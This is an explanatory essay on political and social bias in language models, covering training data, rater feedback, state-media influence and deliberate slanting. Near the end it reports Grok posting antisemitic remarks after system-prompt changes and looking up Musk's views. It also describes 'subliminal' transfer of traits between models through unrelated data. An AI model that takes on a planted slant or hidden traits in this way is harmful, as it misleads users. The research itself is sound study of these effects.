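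Anthropic's paired test could miss this kind of failure. It checks for similar depth and similarly strong evidence in both answers, so a model could earn a high score by writing equally persuasive essays for a well-supported claim and a baseless one. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

Stray and the people who put accuracy first disagree most clearly about which opinions an AI should include. Writing for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stray proposes including positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. He accepts that a chatbot would be tiresome if it hedged every time it mentioned that the earth is round. But he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, or for everyone if an important policy ever depended on the question, and he hopes the arguments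 for a round earth would win.

Someone who puts accuracy first would say that a claim's popularity is not evidence that it is true. If half the country believed a false story about an election, an adviser following Stray's approach would present the story fairly alongside the rebuttal, while one that put accuracy first would say the story is false and explain why. Stray's approach may persuade more believers, since people seldom listen to someone who dismisses them, but it also lets political parties get a false claim a fair hearing by repeating it until enough people believe it.

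Accuracy has its own problems, because somebody has to decide what is accurate. Hickok argues that language models have no mechanism for establishing facts and only reflect patterns in their training text. This goes too far for systems that can look up documents and check calculations, but those systems still depend on someone's judgement about which sources to trust.

Even a perfectly accurate system would have to choose which facts to mention, and Stray warns that omissions and convenient examples can deceive people without any false statements. Checking for errors is not enough to decide how much space each fact should get.

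### Where facts end and values begin

Many political disputes would also continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, though a hard one. But some people think murderers deserve to die whether or not executions deter anyone, and others think the state should never kill a prisoner, even to prevent murders. No study could show that either group is wrong, so an adviser that put accuracy first would still need a way to deal with their disagreement.

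Hall therefore wants models to say when the evidence is overwhelming. When it is mixed, or when the question depends on competing values, they should set out the trade-offs and describe each side in terms its supporters would recognise. Rozado's recommendation and Anthropic's rules are similar. People who start from neutrality and people who start from accuracy can agree on much of this, which leaves them to argue about which questions call for which approach.

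The Gemini answer shows that separating facts from values isn't quite enough. Comparing Hitler with a man who tweets memes requires a moral judgement, and hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be neutral about it. Anthropic deals with such cases by asking Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". But moral consensus varies with time and place, and in the United States in 1850 the same rule would have had a chatbot present both sides of slavery.

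Some questions mix facts and values so thoroughly that any rule is hard to apply. In his other Free Systems essay, Hall imagines a user who asks, "Should gender-affirming medical care for minors be restricted?" Part of this question is factual, since researchers can study whether a treatment improves young people's mental health, what side effects it has and how many patients later regret it. Hall mentions data suggesting that some treatments may harm children, and notes that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines.

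Other parts concern values, such as whether parents, doctors, the young person or the state should have the final say. But questions of fact and value can't be neatly separated. Suppose everyone agreed that the evidence for a treatment was weak. One person might conclude that doctors should stop offering it until they know more. Another might answer that waiting also does harm, and that families should be free to decide under uncertainty, as they do with other treatments. They would disagree about how much evidence a doctor needs before acting. A chatbot that reported only that "the evidence is weak" would be accurate, but many readers would take it as support for a ban.

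The term "gender-affirming care" is also a problem. Supporters prefer it, so a chatbot that repeats it arguably begins to take a side, while one that replaces it may seem to be correcting the user. Using the chatbot in a federal agency would add another difficulty, because the White House lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it treats as part of DEI. An official could accuse the chatbot of dogma for describing the benefits that supporters claim, and a doctor could accuse it of hiding evidence if it left them out.

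Hall doesn't expect developers to draw this line correctly every time. He wants each company to publish when its model stays neutral, when it states a conclusion, and how it handles uncertainty. Outside organisations would check that the company had explained its choices clearly, without imposing one official view of the evidence. A parent asking about restrictions on care could then find out whether the chatbot's maker regards the medical question as settled, and ask another source if that seemed wrong.

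## Do models inherit the biases of the text they learn from?

Models inherit biases from their training text, even when nobody intends it. In pretraining, a model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the word the writer used. Learning any pattern in how people write, including one that comes from prejudice, helps it do this.

Suppose a model has to predict whether the next word in a sentence about a nurse is "his" or "her", and that writers chose "her" in 80 of 100 such sentences. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the writer used. The average penalty is 0.69 if the model gives each word 50 percent and 0.50 if it gives "her" 80 percent. No other probability gives a lower average, so training pushes the model towards 80 percent, whether the writers were describing real nurses or just assuming that nurses are women.

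Models seem to pick up favouritism towards one's own group in the same way. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with post-training clearly did so.

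### Measuring associations between words

Researchers found human prejudices in language software well before chatbots became popular. The best-known demonstration is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which *Science* published in revised form in 2017. The paper examines GloVe, a program that turns each word into a long list of numbers based on the words that appear near it on the web. Words used in similar contexts get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation.

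Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted their method from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker at labeling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. Psychologists still argue about what those reaction times show about a person's attitudes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues avoided that argument because they were studying text, and they used cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

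For a word t and two sets of words A (say, pleasant) and B (unpleasant), *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) gives the score as:

s(t, A, B) = (average similarity of t to the words in A) − (average similarity of t to the words in B)

In an example with invented numbers, "rose" has an average similarity of 0.45 to the pleasant words and 0.15 to the unpleasant ones, so it scores 0.30. "Tulip" scores 0.20, "ant" −0.10 and "wasp" −0.20. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a gap of 0.40. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.21, gives an effect size of 1.9, where the largest possible value is 2.

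With the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects, the effect size was 1.50. Names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. The team also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment and found an effect size of 1.50. In that experiment, economists answered job advertisements with résumés that were identical except for the name, and white-sounding names got 50 percent more interview invitations. These effect sizes can't be compared with results from human subjects, because GloVe blends the writing of everyone in its collection and has no individual people to test.

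The program had learned that people dislike wasps the same way it had learned the racial association. The team could also recover accurate information from it, such as the share of women in different occupations. Nothing in the statistics distinguishes prejudices from other associations, so someone has to know which associations do harm and decide what to do about them.

### Models trained to sound unbiased

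Modern chatbots rarely endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly, so researchers led by Bai turned the association test into a written task. The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must assign each word to one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets five of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

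Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran this test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Without a reasoning step, the average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. When Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned before answering, its score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison used two different models. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Google's and Meta's models.

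Apsel and Jones then tested words with no connection to social groups. People tend to write the neutral word "cause" near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near words like "peace" and "health". Reasoning didn't weaken those associations. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helped the models detect and avoid stereotypes without removing the underlying associations.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further and argues that post-training generally teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. Evidence from *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) is more mixed. It compared questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at one through typical characteristics. All eight models with downloadable weights showed more stereotyping when the question only hinted, but three closed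 commercial models scored almost the same either way. Their developers may have weakened the associations or only taught the models to handle a wider range of questions.

Post-training can even increase bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 with and without post-training, using prompts in which "black" and "white" could refer to race or to colour. The post-trained version was less likely to treat these words as referring to race, and it showed more implicit bias. Training to avoid racial bias may have less effect when the model doesn't recognise that a question concerns race.

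### The politics of the training text

A political opinion is more complicated than a link between two words, so models may not pick up opinions in the same way. This is hard to check because most companies keep their training data secret. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies models whose training data is public. An early version covered OLMo 2, and the current one covers its successor, OLMo 3, and two older models, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

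The researchers drew random samples from each collection, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. The largest sample had about 474,000 documents. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining (broad web text) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
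| OLMo 3, end of pretraining (more selective text) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3, example answers for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference feedback | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

About 94 percent of the main OLMo 3 collection is labelled neutral, which covers recipes and football reports as well as centrist politics. The non-neutral text leans left in every collection. Labelling errors probably don't explain this. On news articles that people had already rated, the labelling method correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so it may well undercount left-leaning text.

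The OLMo 2 version of the study included a separate check of where documents came from. The researchers gave right-leaning outlets extra weight because most of the popular US news outlets on their list lean left. Even with this weighting, left-leaning outlets accounted for 59 to 65 percent of the news documents in the three pretraining collections they checked.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so they put each statement to the models in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. They then compared the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection, with the positions in the training documents. If 300 documents supported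 a policy and 100 opposed it, the documents' score was (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5.

The correlation between the text and the models' answers was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the base models already showed the pattern, so post-training can't be its only source. In the OLMo 2 version, the correlation was almost the same, 0.87, but estimates of the ratio of left to right documents ranged from 2.3 to 12. The documents do seem to lean left, but how far depends a good deal on the collection and the labelling method.

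However, a correlation across eight issues is a rough estimate. If the issues are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The positions in the collections are also so similar that comparing them shows little about how a model trained on different text would turn out. Finally, a language model labeled the documents' positions, so some of the match could come from tendencies it shares with the models under study, though its labels agreed fairly well with human ones.

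In the OLMo 2 version, the models supported an open foreign policy, while the pretraining documents opposed it. But the foreign policy label covered different subjects in the two halves of the comparison. The statements for voters mostly concerned the European Union, while the documents mostly concerned subjects such as the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

To show that text causes a lean, someone has to change the text and see whether the answers change too.

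### An experiment with state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for Chinese state propaganda in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. China's government sends out scripted articles, which newspapers publish as news. The researchers collected about 530,000 of these articles, added about 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, and looked for their wording in CulturaX.

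About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long runs of words with the state's articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent for some search terms. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other pages. The collection held 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but that ratio counts copies of the state's text and not copies of Wikipedia's. When the researchers searched for both in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

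Commercial companies might have filtered this material out of their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that they were trained on text containing those phrases.

For the experiment, the team took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. It trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and another on ordinary web pages without the state's wording. It then gave every version the same question-answering training in English.

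When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model called China an autocracy, and so did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied this and called China a democracy.

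This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because the researchers chose what each version was trained on. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that the effect doesn't come just from training on Chinese text, or on text about Chinese politics. But the 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The conditions also favoured a large effect, because the model had little other Chinese text to counteract the articles, and they came near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. The same 6,400 articles scattered through the training of a large commercial model would probably do much less.

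### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. So if state media influence commercial models, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine people pick the one more favourable to China. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A test with real users' questions gave similar results.

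The pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers, so that the country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more models favoured its government when answering in the local language instead of English. Answers in the local languages didn't show the same trend for questions about the United States or China, so a general tendency to be polite in certain languages is unlikely to explain it.

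These tests used models that companies have since replaced. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same relationship, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

The results for the 37 countries are correlations. People in a country without a free press may praise its government because they fear punishment, because they have heard little criticism of it, or because they like it. In each case the model could be learning from the text, but the state would be responsible for only some of that text. Companies may also do more of their post-training in English, which could change English answers more than Turkmen ones. Combined with the experiment, though, the pattern strongly suggests that training text has some influence on political answers.

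### Which way does web text lean?

Meta said leading models lean left because of the text available online, and Ceron and colleagues' counts support that explanation. But a 2026 report from two American organisations, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, warned that the web text available to AI companies is skewed towards conservative and inaccurate sources.

*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) examined whether 153 US news and political sites allow crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. It found that crawlers could reach less than 40 percent of the material on centre-left sites and nearly 80 percent on far-right ones. Sites with very low ratings for accuracy were about 90 percent open.

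A larger study supports part of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58 percent of neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 20 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4 percent of right-leaning ones. But when they classified about 15,000 websites by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter, about 7 percent of both strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing sites blocked the crawler, compared with 18.5 percent of sites with a mixed audience.

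Whether a site allows crawlers is also a poor guide to how much of its text ends up in a model. An open site may publish very little. A site that blocks crawlers today may have let them in for years, and developers can keep using the old copies. Some publishers block crawlers but sell their articles to particular companies. The web also contains far more than news, including the pages of universities, charities and government offices.

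Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a collection of training text, and found that between its 2020 and 2025 releases the share of text from strongly right-wing outlets grew by 29 percent and the share from strongly left-wing ones by 19 percent. So crawler blocking may be moving new web text somewhat to the right, and further from the centre, while the accumulated stock still leans left. Only counts of actual training text provide much evidence about the models people use now.

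Even those counts depend on how "left" is defined. In FineWeb, strongly left-wing sites used word pairs such as "climate" and "change", or "human" and "rights", much more often than balanced sites did. But a research institute can write about climate change without supporting any party, so a labelling method that treats the subject itself as left-wing will find a left lean in any text about it.

### Why a model may not match its data

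The average lean of a text collection isn't enough to predict the lean of a model, because developers filter the text before training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that some filters have removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities. In OLMo 3, the more selective collection had a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than the broad collection, though one might expect filters that favour polished writing to push a collection to the left.

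Repeated text can also have more influence on a model. A government script printed by 500 newspapers has one author but may appear 500 times in the training data. Developers delete exact duplicates, though lightly edited copies can survive. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little other text. A million people who each express the same opinion in their own words may have less influence.

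The model can also exaggerate a majority pattern. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) mentions an early case in which Zhao and colleagues found that image-labelling systems showed more gender bias than the pictures they were trained on. This can happen when a system always makes the most likely guess. If 70 percent of the cooks in the training pictures are women, the system will label every cook as a woman when the picture is too blurred to tell.

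Chatbots face a similar problem when they turn probabilities into words. Suppose a model gives 60 percent to an answer in favour of a policy and 40 percent to one against. Software that always picks the likelier answer will favour the policy every time. A common compromise is to raise the probabilities to a power greater than one and rescale them, which makes likely answers likelier. Squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16, so after rescaling the model would favour the policy 69 percent of the time. This almost doubles the lean, from 10 points above an even split to 19, without any change to the training text.

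Larger models may pick up some patterns more strongly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that larger models tended to show more implicit bias than smaller ones in Bai's association tests. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Exler and colleagues in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. These differences may not be due to size alone, because larger models are often trained on different text as well.

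### How much does pretraining explain?

The ideal test would be to train the same model several times on collections of text that differ only in their politics. In OLMo 3's main pretraining text, removing only 1.67 percent of the documents, all of them left-leaning, would make left and right equal. A researcher could then give the original model and the balanced model identical post-training and ask both the same questions.

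If the lean disappeared, the political documents would have been its source. If it remained, the cause could be post-training or something in the 94 percent of documents that count as neutral. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to repeat the test with politically balanced post-training, making four models in all. Suppose the original model scored 0.5 towards the left, and balancing only the pretraining text reduced this to 0.2, while balancing only post-training reduced it to 0.4. Pretraining text would then be the larger cause. The model with both changes would show whether the two effects add up. They may not, because later training can change even which countries a model favours.

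Waight and colleagues added documents to an existing model because they found that training many large models from scratch would cost too much. It would cost less to start with a small model whose training data is public, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The results might not hold for the largest commercial models, and only the companies that own those models have the data to repeat the test on them.

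## Do labels, raters and company choices add to the bias or correct it?

The choices developers make after collecting their data can add bias or remove some that was already there. A study of software in American hospitals shows this more clearly than any study of chatbots, because the researchers could see which choice caused the bias and measure the effect of changing it.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

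Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to rank patients by risk. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent.

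Although the software didn't use race, Black patients at that cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The bias came from the label, because the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and hospitals treated that cost as a measure of need. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, the software gave people who received less care the same scores as healthier people. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including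 trouble reaching a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in the label:

| What the software predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
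| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the software somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost, the original label, with an index combining health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84 percent. The study's often-quoted rise in the Black share of the top group, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the gap closed. None of the relabelled versions came near 46.5 percent.

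### Is a machine easier to correct than a person?

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He also helped run the hiring experiment in which employers favoured résumés with white-sounding names. It revealed discrimination across many employers, but not what any particular recruiter was thinking or how to change that thinking. With the hospital software, the team could change the label, rank the patients again and measure the difference.

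The hospital's doctors could look at a patient's records and depart from the ranking, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness from each band would have given 26.9 percent.

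But this bias was unusually easy to find and correct. The team had the software's inputs, its scores, the label and the patients' later health, and companies rarely let outsiders see all of that. The manufacturer was also willing to change its product. Until someone checks it, biased software can do far more damage than a biased doctor because it ranks millions of people.

The researchers also had something close to a right answer, since they could count illnesses and read blood tests. Even those records are imperfect, because people who seldom see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. In politics, researchers can count how often a chatbot supports a tax cut, but they have no comparable record of how often it should. Mullainathan's argument therefore works better for finding political slant than for fixing it.

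### What raters reward

Preference feedback has a similar weakness, because it uses a rater's choice as a measure of an answer's quality. The program that learns to score answers is given two texts and the rater's pick, but not the reason for it. In the usual formula, the probability that raters pick answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If raters pick friendly answers over curt ones three times out of four, the program learns to score the friendly ones about 1.1 higher.

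Suppose the answers in favour of welfare spending are friendlier than the answers against it. The program can't easily distinguish a preference for the tone from a preference for the position, so it may reward both. Raters would then have helped to slant the chatbot without ever expressing a political opinion. Working conditions could matter too. A tired rater, for instance, might start to favour whichever answer is quicker to read. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a rater's state, rather than the quality of the answers, is driving the choices. The proposal is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

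*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open scoring programs gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same subjects. Raters may not be the only cause, because developers usually build a scoring program from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had such programs score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A program built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both with the same raters' choices. Christian and colleagues then trained their own programs on identical data and found the same kind of difference, which was hard to remove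 with more data.

The example answers that a model learns to imitate may matter more than the ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on two popular sets of examples and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with an OpenAI model that often stayed neutral. Training on it raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise coming early. Training on the other set, Alpaca, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points.

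Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference feedback does little to change these positions afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances. That conclusion is a bit too strong, since preference feedback in their experiments raised support for immigration by 2 to 18 points, depending on the method, and one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

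### Which country was in the right?

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether a model's sympathies for particular countries come from its pretraining text, as researchers have often assumed. They compared seven small open models before and after post-training. Three came from Western companies (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four from Chinese ones.

In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model is asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' names to cancel out any tendency to favour whichever came first. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually switched to the other country when the question changed from "more" to "less".

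The results are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards it scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and the fourth, Yi, moved slightly away. All three Western models moved against China.

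So six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would guess from their makers' home countries. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave somewhat stronger evidence. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China, but when it had to write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, its score fell to 0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly.

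The language of the question also mattered. After post-training, Mistral's model scored −1.46 on France in English and 0.45 in French, so it favoured its maker's country only when asked in French. But the English score is unreliable, because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 percent in that language.

Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model may have a preference before post-training that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, so it may reveal existing preferences as well as create new ones. Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any company intended the result.

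### Do models take after their makers?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues used a more natural test. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person.

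American models' answers in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models' answers in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment, and Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

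That fits the popular image of Google and of Elon Musk. But Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar to Grok, which most people wouldn't predict from those companies' reputations. The researchers didn't try to identify causes, and a model's ratings of its own descriptions may not reveal its slant. Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, thinks the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could add up because so many people use these systems.

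*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on United Nations votes and found a different pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet took positions further from those of the United States than from those of any other permanent member of the Security Council, and China's DeepSeek was closest to France. The models may have responded mainly to the humanitarian language of the resolutions and little to any country's interests. Someone can support a resolution without blaming anybody, whereas the airspace question forces a choice between two countries. A model may therefore resemble its maker on one kind of question and not on another.

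### How both stages can matter

Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already had political positions that matched their training text, while Bladon and Bent found that most base models were close to neutral about countries. Both findings can be right because they concern different subjects. A model's position on free childcare might come from the web, and its position on China from post-training.

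The idealized formula for preference feedback also shows how the two stages combine. In logarithms, with g as the gap in scores and β as the penalty for drifting, it becomes a sum:

final log-odds = log-odds after earlier training + g/β

Suppose a model starts out favouring the abolition of the death penalty 60 percent of the time, and raters prefer the opposite answer 55 times out of 100. With β at 1, the model still favours abolition 55 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so only 17 percent of the time. If the raters have no preference on a subject, g is zero and the model's original lean stays the same.

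The share of slant that comes from pretraining therefore varies with the subject and the training settings, so a single percentage would be misleading. The results of Christian and colleagues suggest that g itself depends partly on the pretraining of the model that does the scoring, which further complicates any estimate.

### Building a slant on purpose

Fine-tuning can give a model a chosen slant at little cost. In 2023 Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on right-leaning answers, and called the result RightWingGPT. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) pushed small open models from Meta and Mistral towards opposing ideologies, using another language model to help select and prepare the training data.

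Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how the mix of answers in the training data affects which party's answers a model gives. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another. They trained small open models on reworded versions of some of these questions, and the share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from none to all. Among a Llama model's answers that matched one party's, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the mix.

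Training on an uneven mixture of examples generally produced models whose answers were even more uneven. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models shifted in the same direction but less far. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to the proportions in the mixture. A company could therefore unintentionally end up with a strongly slanted model after training it on mildly one-sided examples.

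Elon Musk's company xAI tried the quicker method of changing Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee for adding it without asking anyone, and the company withdrew it (Fortune, 2025). In July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

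Grok then went well beyond a rightward tilt, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behaviour to an update late on 7 July. The Decoder reports that the update restored an old instruction to match the tone of posts on X, and that the prompt also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI apologised and blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. PolitiFact quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

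Another problem was that the newer Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI added an instruction, quoted by Willison (2025), that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust web pages about Grok's own identity, since a search could turn up the MechaHitler episode. xAI evidently didn't think new instructions were enough, since it also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (quoted in The Decoder, 2025).

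### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model on text written by another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. The new model can copy opinions or habits visible in the text. This probably happened with the WildChat dataset, since models trained on it became more neutral, like the OpenAI model that wrote its answers.

Traits may also spread through text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats too. The researchers called this subliminal learning and didn't observe it when the two models had different base models.

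Liu and colleagues found something similar with political and religious opinions, even between different families of models. They took pairs of Llama models with opposing preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. Smaller models trained on those answers moved towards the preferences of whichever model had written them. This happened with all three tests and all three smaller models.

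It is unclear how far this applies to commercial systems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also exaggerates uneven mixtures, but that doesn't settle whether opinions would still pass between models without LoRA. Until that is known, a developer who trains a model on another model's answers has good reason to test the new model for political slant, even if the answers are all about arithmetic.

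### What each correction costs

Changing the system prompt is easy and takes effect at once, but it may remove only part of a slant. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its preference for China fell by 56 percent when they asked who had acted more justifiably, and by 36 percent when they asked who had acted less justifiably. Liu and colleagues found that instructions worked worst on models that had leaned one way since the first stage of post-training. When told to switch to the other party's answers, models that had started out neutral and later became Democratic did so 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for models that had been Democratic from the start.

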